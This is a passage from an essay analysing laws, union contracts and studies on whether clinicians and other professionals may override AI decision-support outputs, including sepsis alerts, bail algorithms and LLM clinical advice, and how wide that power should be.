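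The directive does not define a proper override. It protects reviewers for exercising their functions, which would hardly include restoring friends' accounts, but it is less clear how far it protects a reviewer who is honest and often wrong. National legislatures or courts will have to settle that. Member states have until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Until a state does so, a reviewer there generally cannot enforce Article 10 against a private platform. Countries may also word the protection differently, so she would need to check the national statute.

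Article 10 is a good model for a hospital rule, though it does not itself help hospital nurses. It attaches authority and protection to the same job in the same paragraph, so anyone who has one automatically has the other.

### The Right to Override Act

Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal introduced S. 2997 in October 2025. The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. Even if it lapses, it is worth reading closely because its clauses cover most of the questions a hospital would face in writing its own rule.

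The bill would apply to anyone who employs or engages health professionals, including hospitals, insurers and school nurses' offices. It covers doctors with admitting privileges at a hospital that doesn't employ them, and insurance staff who decide whether a plan will pay for treatment. It defines decision support to include software based on clinical guidelines as well as systems trained on data, so a hospital could not avoid the bill's requirements by arguing that its sepsis alert was too simple to count as AI.

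Section 101 would require an employer that uses AI decision support to have a policy allowing a professional to override an output in a timely manner if, in her judgment at the time, this was appropriate for the patient or necessary to comply with the law. Because this test depends on what the professional thought when she acted, Melissa Beebe, who doubted the sepsis alert for her leukaemia patient, would have passed it if she had overridden the alert, even if the patient had turned out to have sepsis.

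This is broader than the Federation of State Medical Boards' standard-of-care ground, because it would cover even a doctor's choice between two acceptable treatments. The bill also does not require professionals to record their reasons or call a physician first. A hospital might require a written reason, but making a nurse wait for approval would be hard to reconcile with an override "in a timely manner".

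Section 201 would forbid an employer to take an adverse employment action against a professional for overriding an output in a way consistent with section 101. The definition of adverse employment action has eleven items. It covers dismissal, suspension, demotion, disciplinary action and retaliatory investigations. It also covers more burdensome schedules, missed promotions, lost pay, benefits or training, loss of admitting privileges, unsuitable duties, changes in where the person may practise, and poor performance reviews. Two catch-all items cover anything else that leaves the professional materially worse off. The smaller items matter because managers can use them to punish someone without saying so.

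The protection has limits that a hospital might not want to copy. The bill covers only overrides, so Section 201 does not protect a professional who opts out of a tool before it produces an output, or one who follows a faulty output and takes the blame. Hart's case would be arguable because, although he made a decision contrary to the alert, a hospital could claim it was disciplining him for disobeying the charge nurse.

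The bill's rules of proof would help Hart answer that claim. For complaints to the Department of Labor, the bill uses the burdens of proof from a federal law protecting aviation whistleblowers. Hart would have to show only that the override contributed to the hospital's decision. The hospital would then have to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have disciplined him anyway.

Section 101 would also require each employer to tell staff about the override policy and train them to use it. The training would have to cover when an override is appropriate, how to carry one out, and where the system may be biased or otherwise limited. These requirements would address Beebe's problem fairly directly, since she and her hospital disagreed about what its rules were. A separate clause would restrict the sharing of data on individual professionals' overrides.

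The bill would require each employer to have a committee on decision support with at least as many non-managers as managers, including members from any union that represents the staff. The committee would advise on policy, meet at least once a quarter and report its findings. The employer would have to review its suggestions but could reject them. The committee would have no power under the bill to switch off a tool and no role in judging individual overrides. These limits leave responsibility with the employer, but they could frustrate a committee that reported the same fault every quarter.

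The Department of Health and Human Services would enforce the bill's requirements to adopt a policy, train staff and set up a committee, using its existing procedures for complaints about the handling of health data. The Department of Labor would handle retaliation, with fines of up to $76,987 per violation, or $769,870 for repeat violations.

A professional could also sue the employer for retaliation in federal court. She could recover her actual losses, including back pay, or up to three times that amount. The court could add between $5,000 and $20,000 for each adverse employment action, order the employer to pay her legal fees, and reinstate her temporarily while the case went on. An arbitration agreement signed when she took the job would not stop her from suing. Temporary reinstatement may be the most useful of these remedies because it would give her an income while she waited for damages,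 which could take years.

Retaliation against whistleblowers carries higher damages, between $10,000 and $100,000 per violation, so punishing someone for a complaint looks riskier than punishing them for an override. The difference may be smaller than it appears, because section 202 also covers anyone who exercises "any right provided under this Act", and a professional punished for an override could argue that both sections applied.

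Section 303 states that the bill is no defence to a malpractice or negligence claim over care provided through an override. Under the bill, Hart's hospital could not have dismissed him for the override if he had been wrong about the fluids, but his patient's family could have sued him. This is reasonable, because a patient injured by careless treatment deserves compensation whether or not the clinician was disagreeing with software, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives clinicians a reason to use the power carefully.

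### What California signed

California's unions pressed Newsom to sign nine AI bills in 2026. *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* (Johnson, 2026) reports that he signed seven and vetoed two that would have protected health care workers. The new laws therefore left out the group with the most developed case for a right to override AI. Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Labor Federation, welcomed the laws but said work remained on AI in health care.

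AB 1979 gives clinicians authority in general terms. From 1 January 2027, health facilities, clinics and doctors' offices must take reasonable steps to preserve a licensed provider's ability to exercise independent judgment when decision support informs a patient's care, according to the law firm briefing *California Enacts New Safeguards For Clinical AI And Health Care Chatbot Privacy* (Sheppard, 2026). The law also prohibits these organisations from using AI to perform clinical functions that require a licence, or to direct unlicensed staff in performing them.

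Another law firm's summary, Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), describes the duty as ensuring that the provider exercises independent judgment. Under that reading, a hospital might check whether a clinician has looked at the patient before accepting an alert, whereas a hospital that only has to preserve her ability to judge should remove whatever stops her from disagreeing. Mia Bonta, the Assembly member who wrote the law, described it in terms of preserving that ability, saying in a statement released by National Nurses United that it ensures professionals "retain the ability to exercise professional judgment" when decision support informs care.

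Hart and Beebe could both cite AB 1979 if their cases arose in California after it takes effect. It would be hard to say that a protocol preserved a nurse's judgment if it forced her to act on every alert, whatever she found at the bedside. Disciplining her for using that judgment might also breach the law, since a hospital arguably cannot preserve an ability by punishing people who use it. But this is an inference from a general duty. Azra Bihorac's essay *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (Nonalgorithmic, 2026) points out that the proposed protections for disagreeing with an algorithm did not become law.

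The enforcement provisions are much better suited to stopping an AI system from acting as a doctor than to helping a nurse get her job back from her employer. According to Sheppard, a doctor's violation falls under the state's medical boards, and licensing boards can seek court orders where a violation amounts to practising without a licence.

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will bar employers in every field from disciplining or dismissing someone based on software output alone, according to Holland & Knight. A person must corroborate the decision with other evidence, such as a personnel file, a supervisor's review or the employee's work. Employers also may not use such software to retaliate against employees for exercising their rights. PYMNTS's *AI Can't Fire You in California Without a Human* reports the same requirement for supporting evidence.

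If a hospital's dashboard ranked nurses by how often they follow alerts and marked one as a poor performer, SB 947 would not let the hospital suspend her based on the ranking alone. But her manager could open the chart, confirm that she had overridden five alerts, and suspend her for that. SB 947 requires the employer to check that the software is right about what the nurse did, but not to consider whether she was entitled to do it. It would give more protection to a nurse whom the dashboard had confused with someone else.

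### Why AB 2575 failed

AB 2575 would have dealt with that gap. GovBuddy's *AB 2575* (2026), a legislative tracking page, reprints the enrolled text, the final version that both houses passed on 31 August. Section 2821(a) would have made it California's public policy that workers giving direct patient care are free to use their professional judgment within their scope of practice. Even outside the bill's own procedures, a nurse suing over her dismissal could have cited this section as the clear statement of public policy that the nurse in *Warthen* could not find in her profession's code.

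Section 2821(b)(1) would have prohibited an employer from retaliating against such a worker "based solely on the worker's override of, or reliance on," the output of a decision support system. It was better than the U.S. Senate bill in protecting reliance as well as overrides. If the law protects only overrides, a cautious nurse might override a doubtful alert because that is safer for her career.

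The worker would still have had to meet the standard of care, stay within her scope of practice and follow the employer's written policies. A hospital might have used the last duty to defeat the protection by writing a policy that required nurses to follow every alert. Under section 2821(b)(2)(B), however, a policy that required a worker to accept an output, defer to it or refrain from overriding it would not have counted as one of her duties.

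Beebe believed she needed a physician's approval to override, and a rule like that would have tested that wording. A nurse could argue that the rule required her to refrain from overriding until the physician agreed. The hospital could reply that it was an ordinary rule about who decides what, and that physicians were free to override. The text supports the nurse slightly better because it applies to the individual worker, but a drafter could settle the point by saying whether an employer may require workers to consult someone.

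According to Holland & Knight, Newsom objected that the "solely based on" test was impractical and that the Labor Commissioner, the state official who would have handled complaints, lacked the medical expertise to judge clinical standards of care. Nonalgorithmic describes the second objection in similar terms.

On paper, the bill already addressed the objection about expertise, because the Commissioner's job was to find out why the employer had acted, which labour officials do routinely. Section 2821(b)(3) would have let the Commissioner consider evidence about the employer's reasons, including a claim that the worker's care was substandard, but it did not require the Commissioner to decide whether that claim was true. A ruling on retaliation would not have settled any malpractice case or action against the worker's licence.

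In practice, it would be difficult to judge the hospital's motive without also judging the nurse's care. Suppose a nurse withholds fluids despite an alert, the patient dies, and the hospital dismisses the nurse for failing to meet the standard of care. The override and the alleged failure are the same act. The Commissioner could look for signs of a pretext, such as the hospital having kept other nurses who made similar mistakes without overriding an alert, or a manager having complained by email about the nurse's override rate before anyone had reviewed the death. Without such evidence, the Commissioner would want to know whether a competent nurse could have made the same decision, because a hospital that calls sensible care incompetent is probably hiding its real reason. That is a clinical question, even if the Commissioner does not have to answer it formally.

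The word "solely" would have made the difficulty worse, because the worker would have had to rule out every other reason for her dismissal, including clinical ones, to win. Few dismissals have only one cause, and an employer that resented an override could usually cite a late chart entry or an old complaint as another reason. So Newsom's objection to the test is sound, although it also supports a stronger bill. The California Hospital Association might want a narrower test and the nurses' unions a wider one, but both could agree that this one would be hard to apply.

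The Senate bill's rule of proof would remove part of the problem, because the worker would need to show only that the override contributed to the employer's decision. The employer would have to prove the rest. Federal labour officials already handle aviation complaints this way. They can protect an airline mechanic who reasonably believed he was reporting a safety violation without establishing that the aircraft was unsafe. California could do the same for clinicians, or keep the Commissioner and send disputed clinical questions to a licensing board or a panel of practitioners. Either change would address Newsom's point about expertise better than an instruction that the Commissioner need not decide.

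The bill's history suggests that its drafters tried to meet that point late. The version of 18 June, in LegiScan's *AB 2575* (2026), already had the "based solely on" test but had nothing like section 2821(b)(3), no duty to follow written policies, and no exception for policies that forbid overrides. Amendments over the summer added all three and removed a set of disclosure duties. The June text would have made hospitals give staff, on request, a list of their decision support systems, with information on how each one worked and its limits. An earlier draft would have made hospitals notify staff of their power to override.

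People who want to borrow from AB 2575 should therefore check which version they have. Capitol Weekly's *ab 2575 rage against the machine* describes the disclosure duties as part of the bill, which was correct when the article was written. The summary at the top of GovBuddy's page still includes them, but the enrolled text below it does not. Their removal matters because a right to override would not have helped nurses who did not know they had it.

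According to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*, the bill would have prohibited a hospital from taking adverse action against a worker who overrode an output "even when a patient is harmed". That is true if the override was the hospital's only complaint. But the hospital could still have disciplined a worker whose care fell below the standard, which is when patients are most likely to be harmed. National Nurses United, in a press release carried by Targeted News Service, called the veto "a green light to discipline nurses" who override unsafe AI. But the veto left hospitals with the disciplinary powers they already had, and AB 1979 may limit those slightly.

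Newsom commended the bill's aims and urged the legislature to revisit them, according to Holland & Knight. A revised version might pass if it replaced the "solely" test and left the clinical questions to clinicians.

### Blaming the worker who did not override

AB 2575 also dealt with workers who follow an AI output that turns out to be wrong. Suppose an algorithm misreads a patient's leukaemia as sepsis, a nurse follows the alert, and the treatment injures the patient. The patient sues the company that built the system and the hospital that chose it. Both might argue that the nurse's failure to catch the error was a superseding cause, meaning a later event so independent of the original wrong that it releases the earlier wrongdoer from liability.

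California law already prevents a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. AB 2575 would also have barred anyone who developed, modified, selected or deployed a decision support system from using as a defence the fact that a human failed to override it. Without that second rule, a vendor can still try to shift the whole loss to that person.

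The bill would still have let defendants present evidence about causation and the comparative fault of other people. A jury could have found the nurse 30% to blame and the vendor 70%, but the vendor could not have argued that her share of the fault cancelled its own. Defendants could also have shown that they took reasonable precautions, such as clearly warning the hospital about the system's limits. The bar would not have applied in malpractice suits against licensed people giving direct care, so a doctor who had chosen a tool for her own practice could still have used the defence when a patient sued her.

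Hospitals and vendors can argue that decision support is designed for trained users, and that a system that is safe when a clinician checks it may be unsafe otherwise. If the clinician does not check, it can seem unfair to hold the vendor responsible. But the bill let the vendor make that argument to reduce its share of the fault. The complete defence is harder to justify, particularly where nurses believe they may not override the system. A hospital that told its nurses to follow every alert, and then blamed one in court for doing so, would be relying on a power to override that it had denied them.

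The clause would also have made it riskier for an employer to leave refusal undefined. As long as a deployer can blame the last person who handled a decision, a vague statement that clinicians have the final word helps its legal defence. A clear rule with proper training and enough time to check outputs costs more and does not strengthen that defence. According to Nonalgorithmic, Newsom's veto message does not discuss the clause, so his view of it is unknown. Supporters could reintroduce it as a separate bill, since neither of his reported objections applies to it.

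### Union contracts

Unions can sometimes negotiate contract protections that they have failed to obtain by statute. Section 304 of the US Senate bill would preserve collective agreements, and the EU's AI Act allows agreements that are more favourable to workers.

Even a union contract that does not mention AI may help a nurse who declines an AI recommendation. Most American union contracts let employers discipline staff only for just cause. If the union challenges a penalty, an independent arbitrator typically asks whether the employee knew the rule, whether the rule was reasonable and whether the employer applied it evenly. A hospital would have trouble meeting that standard if it disciplined a nurse for departing from a protocol it had publicly described as recommended but not required. An employee without a union contract usually has no such hearing.

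But just cause is less useful to a nurse deciding whether to follow an order than to one contesting discipline afterwards. Arbitrators generally expect employees to obey first and file a grievance later, with exceptions chiefly for orders that are illegal or would endanger the employee. An order that would endanger a patient fits those exceptions less clearly, and if Hart had given the fluids, a later grievance could not have undone it. A clause that expressly allows nurses to override AI outputs would remove the doubt before they had to act.

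Contract terms on AI often cover matters other than refusal. The clause that Beebe used to request talks about the BioButton gave nurses influence over the tool, but it did not specify what a nurse could do if she doubted an alert during a shift.

Nurses at several large private hospitals in New York ended a strike in February 2026 with contracts that, according to their union, included safeguards on AI. A later dispute at Montefiore, one of the hospital systems, concerned the replacement of nurses. Job security matters for refusal authority because a nurse who has been replaced cannot challenge the software. But a promise not to replace nurses does not give them the right to decline the software's recommendations, so a union that wants both protections should bargain for both. Most American nurses do not belong to a union, and their nearest substitute for a contract is a written rule that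 their hospital adopts voluntarily.

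## Deciding how wide the power should be: what overrides do to outcomes

The Right to Override Act would give clinicians a wider power to override than the Federation of State Medical Boards' guidance gives doctors. How wide the power should be depends partly on whether overrides make decisions better or worse. Studies in child protection, bail courts and primary care seem to conflict. Call screeners in Pennsylvania noticed many of a faulty system's mistakes, but most judges in one American city did worse when they overrode a bail algorithm than they would have by following it.

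### Catching a wrong score

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania gave its child welfare hotline a statistical tool to help staff decide which calls to investigate. The tool turned the county's records on a family into a score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted risk that the county would remove a child from home or that someone would call about the child again. If the score for removal risk reached 18, the tool labelled the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the worker could decline to investigate only with a supervisor's approval.

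The county later discovered that a fault had corrupted some of the tool's inputs, often by supplying zeros in place of the recorded values. Because the county disclosed the fault, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) could compare the scores that workers saw with the scores they should have seen. It would be unethical to run such an experiment deliberately, because it would mean giving staff false information about children at risk.

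The researchers looked at 11,802 referrals in which the worker had a real choice. Workers investigated 66% of the calls that carried the mandatory label, but 57% of those that carried it by mistake. They were better at noticing scores that were too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the rest. These extra investigations seem to have been well targeted. After investigators visited, the county offered services to more than half of the families whose scores in this range were too low, compared with 15% of the others.

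This is good evidence that people can catch some errors, but workers still sent investigators to most of the families the tool had mislabelled, and a needless investigation can frighten a family. The study also measures workers against the score the tool would have given with the right inputs. It therefore shows that they could often tell when the software had lost information, but not that they could beat the tool when it was working properly.

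De-Arteaga and colleagues think several features of the job helped. Workers heard the call themselves and could open the original records, which were correct even when the tool's inputs were wrong. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed. Staff hired later might not have the same skill, but the researchers could not test this with their data.

### Overruling a working algorithm

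Bail judges have a harder task, because the algorithm they override is usually working as intended. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where judges receive a risk score and a recommendation to release or detain each defendant before trial. By law, the judges may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or commit a new crime.

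A lenient judge will see more misconduct than a strict one simply because she releases more people. To avoid penalising leniency, the researchers compared each judge's results with those the algorithm would have achieved by releasing the same share of defendants. On this measure, 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Judges' overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of the judges did no better than if they had chosen their overrides at random.

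The remaining 10% of judges beat the algorithm, and their decisions were also fairer. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics, so a court could not have identified them by their override rates. They had no more years of experience, although they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. They seem to have differed mainly in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug problems and finances, while the others put more weight on demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted after hearing a case in which someone on pretrial release had been arrested for a serious violent offence, becoming more likely to detain other defendants whose risk was low.

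Hiring managers show a similar pattern. A 2018 study by Hoffman, Kahn and Li, cited by Angelova and colleagues, found that managers who overrode more often ended up with worse hires. This suggests that much of what managers learn in an interview does not help them choose, even though they learn things that a test does not measure.

Overrides can also affect some groups more than others. Albright's *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A recommendation of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in borderline cases, but judges varied in how closely they followed the recommendations, which widened the gap between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores. In Allegheny County, by contrast, investigation rates fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children after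 the tool was introduced, and De-Arteaga and colleagues found no sign that workers' overrides were adding to racial disparities. Deployers therefore have to check whether human discretion corrects an algorithm's bias or makes it worse.

### Clinicians who ignore good advice, and bad

The systems in Allegheny County and the bail courts were statistical models that produced a score. Newer clinical systems use large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to comment on a clinician's whole plan. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, has one that checks the record as the clinician fills it in. A green mark means it found no concerns, and a yellow mark offers advice the clinician may ignore. A red mark opens a warning she must acknowledge before continuing, but she can still leave her plan unchanged.

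*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared 39,849 visits to clinicians with and without this tool. Independent doctors reviewed a sample of the records and found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

At first, these clinicians left a red warning unresolved in 35–40% of visits. Colleagues whose software generated warnings but did not display them had a similar rate, so displaying the warnings was making little difference. Penda then made the tool faster and more reliable, coached its staff, and showed clinicians how they compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% for clinicians who could see the warnings and stayed at 40% for those who could not. The reduction in treatment errors also grew, from about 4% in the first month, which could have been chance, to 13% afterwards.

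This suggests that many clinicians had been passing over good advice. However, Penda improved the software and coached its staff during the same rollout, so either could explain the change. Clinicians may also have left some warnings unresolved because they never read them, not because they refused the advice. OpenAI, which makes the model, paid for the study, and several of its employees co-wrote it.

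A randomised trial later tested nearly the same tool in the same chain of clinics. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without the tool and followed 9,691 patients. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of the others. Adjusting for differences between clinics and clinicians shifted the estimate in the tool's favour, but the difference could still be due to chance. The trial was too small to rule out a modest benefit.

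The trial also produced the most detailed evidence so far on how clinicians respond to warnings. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 red warnings and rated 92% of them mostly or definitely safe and appropriate. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the clinicians' response was justified in only 28.4% of cases.

Outright refusal cannot have been the main problem, so these figures are a weaker argument against letting clinicians override than they first appear. The panel faulted 716 decisions, but clinicians had rejected the advice entirely in only 232 cases. In at least 484 of the faulted decisions, therefore, the clinician had followed some of the advice. A stricter rule on refusal would do little about a clinician who agrees with a warning but acts on only part of it.

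Experts who review advice afterwards may also think too highly of it. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues tested this at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria (*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, 2026). Community health workers with three years of training saw 660 patients and wrote a plan for each. They could then revise the plan after receiving comments from a language model. A doctor at the clinic also examined and treated each patient, and later compared the two versions of the plan without being told which was which.

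The doctors found errors in 64% of the original plans and in almost as many of the revised ones. But academic physicians found substantially fewer errors in the revised plans when they reviewed the written records of 59 of these patients. The researchers had selected those patients because their plans were rated especially harmful or had changed a lot. The clinic doctors saw no clear improvement in the same 59 cases. The academics had more training and may have been better judges of long-term risks such as high blood pressure, while the clinic doctors had met the patients and may have had a better idea of what would work. We can't tell from the study which group was right, but their disagreement is a reason for caution about the Kenyan panel's verdict.

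The Nigerian health workers were also poor at telling good advice from bad. They followed 34% of the model's recommendations overall. By the researchers' counts, they followed about 37% of those that would have brought the plan closer to the doctor's and about 34% of those that would have moved it further away. When the model advised one worker to confirm a positive malaria test before starting treatment, the worker removed the test from the plan and kept the drug. Workers said after 95% of visits that the model had helped them provide better care, so their satisfaction did not indicate whether the advice had helped.

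None of these people were treating patients based on the AI's advice, and they might have been more careful if they had been. The doctor's plan is also an imperfect standard. Still, a health worker who accepts good and bad advice at nearly the same rate provides little protection against the bad advice, even though she rejects most of the system's recommendations.

Clinicians can benefit from an AI system without spotting all of its mistakes. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians from six American health systems a limited time to decide whether simulated trauma patients needed a blood transfusion or brain surgery. The researchers deliberately made some of the AI recommendations wrong. Clinicians were still more likely to decide correctly with the recommendations and a summary of the patient's information than with no AI. The summary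 alone produced no significant improvement, but the experiment was small, and it also found no significant difference between the summary alone and the summary with recommendations.

Wrong advice can do damage when professionals cannot recognise it. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier study in which radiologists struggled to tell whether AI predictions were correct and made poor decisions when the predictions were wrong. In another experiment, non-experts were more likely to move away from a wrong prediction when they had more time. A hospital that lets nurses override alerts but gives them only a few seconds to consider each one may therefore get little benefit.

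### Why the findings differ

The most important difference is whether the professional has useful information that the model lacks. Allegheny's workers could read the correct records and had heard the caller. The best judges used relevant information they had about defendants' lives. The Nigerian health workers wrote the notes the model based its advice on, so neither had the information that the workers failed to ask the patient for. When the researchers gave the model the doctors' descriptions of the same patients, its advice on laboratory tests improved somewhat, but it still made more than one recommendation per patient that would have moved the plan away from the doctor's.

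Extra information can mislead, so having it is not enough to justify an override. All the judges saw defendants in person, yet most of them did worse than an algorithm without that information. A rule that allows an override whenever the professional has information the system lacks would have covered nearly every bad override in that city. A better test would be whether the information is relevant to the decision and a colleague could check it. That test would allow an override based on a dialysis catheter but not one based on a general impression that a defendant seems untrustworthy.

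The quality of the model also matters. Allegheny's workers looked good partly because some of the scores they rejected were wrong. In Nigeria, 35% of the model's recommendations would have moved the plan further from the doctor's, so making workers follow all of them would have been a poor remedy for the workers' bad judgment. The technology has also changed since these studies. The Kenyan trial used GPT-4o, which was already an older model when the results came out, and Agweyu and colleagues describe their findings as a benchmark for its time rather than a fixed estimate of what such systems can do.

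Researchers also have trouble finding out what would have happened if the professional had decided differently. A judge who detains a defendant never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court. If a hotline worker decides against an investigation, any abuse in that home may stay hidden. Angelova and colleagues relied on the fact that courts assign defendants to judges more or less at random. The outcomes of defendants released by lenient judges therefore give a reasonable estimate of what would have happened to people whom stricter judges detained.

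The Kenyan studies compared clinicians who had the tool with clinicians who did not, so they measured the effect of providing it, including any overrides. They did not compare clinicians free to override with clinicians who had to comply. The published evidence therefore does not show whether patients would have done better if Penda had made its red warnings binding.

Hospitals face the same problem when they review their own cases. If a nurse withholds fluids and the patient dies, everyone can see that the death followed an override. If she gives the fluids because of a false alert and the patient spends two extra days in hospital, probably nobody will connect the two. A review that counts only the harm after overrides will make refusal look more dangerous than it is.

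### How sure should a professional be?

A nurse does not need to be certain that an alert is wrong before she overrides it. How sure she should be depends on how much harm each mistake would do. Suppose that following a wrong alert does 1 unit of harm, perhaps from an unnecessary course of antibiotics, and that ignoring a correct one does 4. If the chance that the alert is wrong is *q*, the expected harm is *q* × 1 from following it and (1 − *q*) × 4 from refusing. Refusing is better only if *q* is greater than 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.

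The same formula works for other levels of harm. Overriding an output is justified only if the chance that it is wrong exceeds the harm from ignoring a correct output, divided by the sum of that harm and the harm from following a wrong one. The figures below are illustrations, not measurements.

| Example | Cost of following a wrong output | Cost of ignoring a correct one | Refuse if the chance that it is wrong exceeds |
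|---|---|---|---|
| Blood test for possible sepsis | 1 | 19 | 95% |
| Antibiotics for possible sepsis | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| Choice between two similar drugs | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| Early discharge of a frail patient | 4 | 1 | 20% |

If a hospital set one standard of proof for refusing all of these recommendations, it would be wrong for most of them. It should be easy to refuse a recommendation to send a frail patient home, since keeping her another night does little harm even if the system was right. It should be much harder to refuse a blood test for a life-threatening infection. Given these harms, Melissa Beebe could have been right to doubt the sepsis alert for her leukaemia patient and still right to draw the blood, unless she was at least 95% sure the alert was wrong. The risk of infection from the blood draw, which worried her, would lower that threshold.

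The nurse also needs to know roughly how often the alerts are wrong. Elven Mitchell, the intensive care nurse at Kaiser Permanente, thought that about half of the alerts he received were false. At that rate, a nurse with no other information should still act on an alert under the 80% threshold. To justify refusing, she would need to notice something about the patient that is four times as likely when the alert is wrong as when it is right, which would raise the odds that it is wrong from even to four to one, or 80%.

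Estimates of how often alerts are wrong can vary widely, even for almost the same system. In the 2026 Kenyan trial, the panel rated only about 4% of red warnings as unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. In the 2025 study, reviewers found no significant diagnostic error in 54% of the visits that ended with a red mark for diagnosis. The two groups judged different things, because advice can be reasonable even if the clinician's original plan was acceptable. If 54% of warnings are wrong, a nurse using the 80% threshold needs only fairly modest evidence to justify refusing one. If only 4% are wrong, she needs evidence that is more than 90 times as likely with a wrong warning as with a right one. A deployer should therefore decide what counts as a wrong output before quoting an accuracy figure to its staff.

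These calculations assume that the nurse cares only about the patient. *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2022) models a professional who also expects to suffer personally if she overrides a recommendation and turns out to be wrong. In the antibiotics example, suppose fear of discipline makes ignoring a correct alert 4 units worse for the nurse. She will then refuse only if the chance that the alert is wrong exceeds 8/9, or about 89%. When that chance is between 80% and 89%, she will follow alerts she should refuse, which is worse for the patient. Albright's finding about bail judges fits this model, because a judge may fear blame less when the algorithm supports a release.

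Paperwork and delay can have an even stronger effect, because the nurse faces them whether or not she is right. If the burden of getting approval equals half a unit, her threshold rises from 80% to 90%. If it equals a full unit, she will never refuse, even when she is certain the alert is wrong, because complying is no worse for her than asking for permission. This may help explain why nurses who are sure of their judgment still comply.

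McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that a system could withhold its recommendation when its prediction is least certain. A sepsis system might then alert staff only about patients who are clearly at risk, leaving nurses to decide about borderline patients without worrying about contradicting it. The hospital would lose the information from borderline alerts, so the idea makes most sense where staff are afraid to override and those alerts are not very informative.

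### Will better models make refusal harmful?

One argument against a right to refuse is that as AI systems improve, a larger share of overrides will reject correct advice. The right may therefore be sensible today and dangerous in a few years, particularly if a union contract or a statute has made it hard to change. The calculation supports part of this argument. If refusing a correct alert does four times as much harm as following a wrong one, a nurse needs evidence that favours refusal by four to one when half of the alerts are wrong, and by 36 to one when only 10% are wrong. Many hunches that justify overriding a mediocre system would therefore be too weak to justify overriding a very good one.

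But some good reasons for refusing are unrelated to the prediction's accuracy. Adam Hart's patient had a dialysis catheter, so the usual treatment for sepsis could harm her even if the alert was correct. A more accurate algorithm would still have flagged her, because the catheter was not evidence against sepsis. The hospital could have avoided the problem by giving the system information about her kidneys and letting it adjust the treatment, but the system would then lack some other relevant fact about another patient.

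Better models can also receive bad data. In Allegheny County, faulty database queries produced false zeros, and a more sophisticated model would have received the same ones. People who could look at the original records provided a check that did not depend on those queries. That check may weaken if professionals come to rely on the system and lose practice in deciding without it, a risk that Agweyu and colleagues also raise. Removing the power to override would be unwise when staff are becoming less likely to notice that they need it.

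An average accuracy figure can hide large differences between groups of patients. A system that is wrong about 10% of patients overall might be wrong about half of those with leukaemia, if the disease changes the measurements the system relies on. An oncology nurse should then use the accuracy figure for her own patients.

The objection is right that the width of the power should not be permanent. A deployer can narrow it for a particular output if local testing shows that overrides are making decisions worse, and widen it again if the software or the patients change. Evidence that a new model scores better on a test, or agrees more often with experts who read records, would not justify removing the power. The deployer would need to know that staff were rejecting correct advice in real cases and that people were worse off as a result.

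### Free override, a second opinion, or a senior's decision

None of the studies randomly assigned professionals to different override rules, so the choice between rules relies on inference. The evidence favours choosing a rule for each kind of output, and a hospital may well need all three.

A professional who has examined the patient should have free override, without needing anyone's permission, when the system recommends a risky or intrusive step such as early discharge or a large dose of fluid. She may well have noticed something that the system could not detect, and following a wrong recommendation could do serious harm. Free override also suits a doctor's choice between similar treatments, drafts of clinical notes, and minor advice such as Penda's yellow marks, because little is lost if she turns down a good suggestion.

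A second opinion makes more sense when an output warns of a serious danger and the professional wants to do nothing about it. Sepsis alerts usually fit this description, as do calls to a child protection hotline that the tool rates as high risk. Allegheny, for example, required workers to get a supervisor's approval to close a call with the mandatory label. They still closed about a third of those calls, so requiring approval does not necessarily end overrides. Nobody knows how many more they would have closed without the rule, or whether those extra decisions would have been right.

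The person who gives the second opinion should look at the patient or the original file, not just the score. Otherwise she knows no more than the system does. She must also be quick to reach, because an hour's wait can harm a patient with sepsis more than either mistake would. If the alert calls for several steps, the rule can separate them. A nurse in Hart's position could take the vital signs and prepare for treatment straight away, hold back only the fluids, and call a physician about those. This protects the patient against a missed infection while the two of them discuss whether the fluids are too dangerous.

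Only senior staff should be able to override the system when the frontline worker has no useful information beyond what the system has, the system has done well in local tests, and a mistaken refusal would be hard to reverse. In most hospitals, few decisions will meet all three conditions. Most of the judges would have done better to follow the algorithm, but this is not a reason to reserve more decisions for senior staff, because the judges were already the senior people in the room and their years of experience did not predict whose overrides were good. A deployer that wants to limit overrides to the people who are best at them should review staff members' past decisions or test them on sample cases instead of relying on job titles.

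More training does seem to help when it covers the decision itself. In Nigeria, doctors ordered malaria tests for 24% of patients, compared with 54% in the health workers' original plans, and missed almost no additional cases. It would be reasonable to have a doctor review the plans of less trained staff who use such a system. The doctor should review the advice they accept as well as the advice they reject, because the Nigerian workers were about as likely to accept a bad recommendation as a good one. Restricting only their refusals would have left patients exposed to the system's mistakes.

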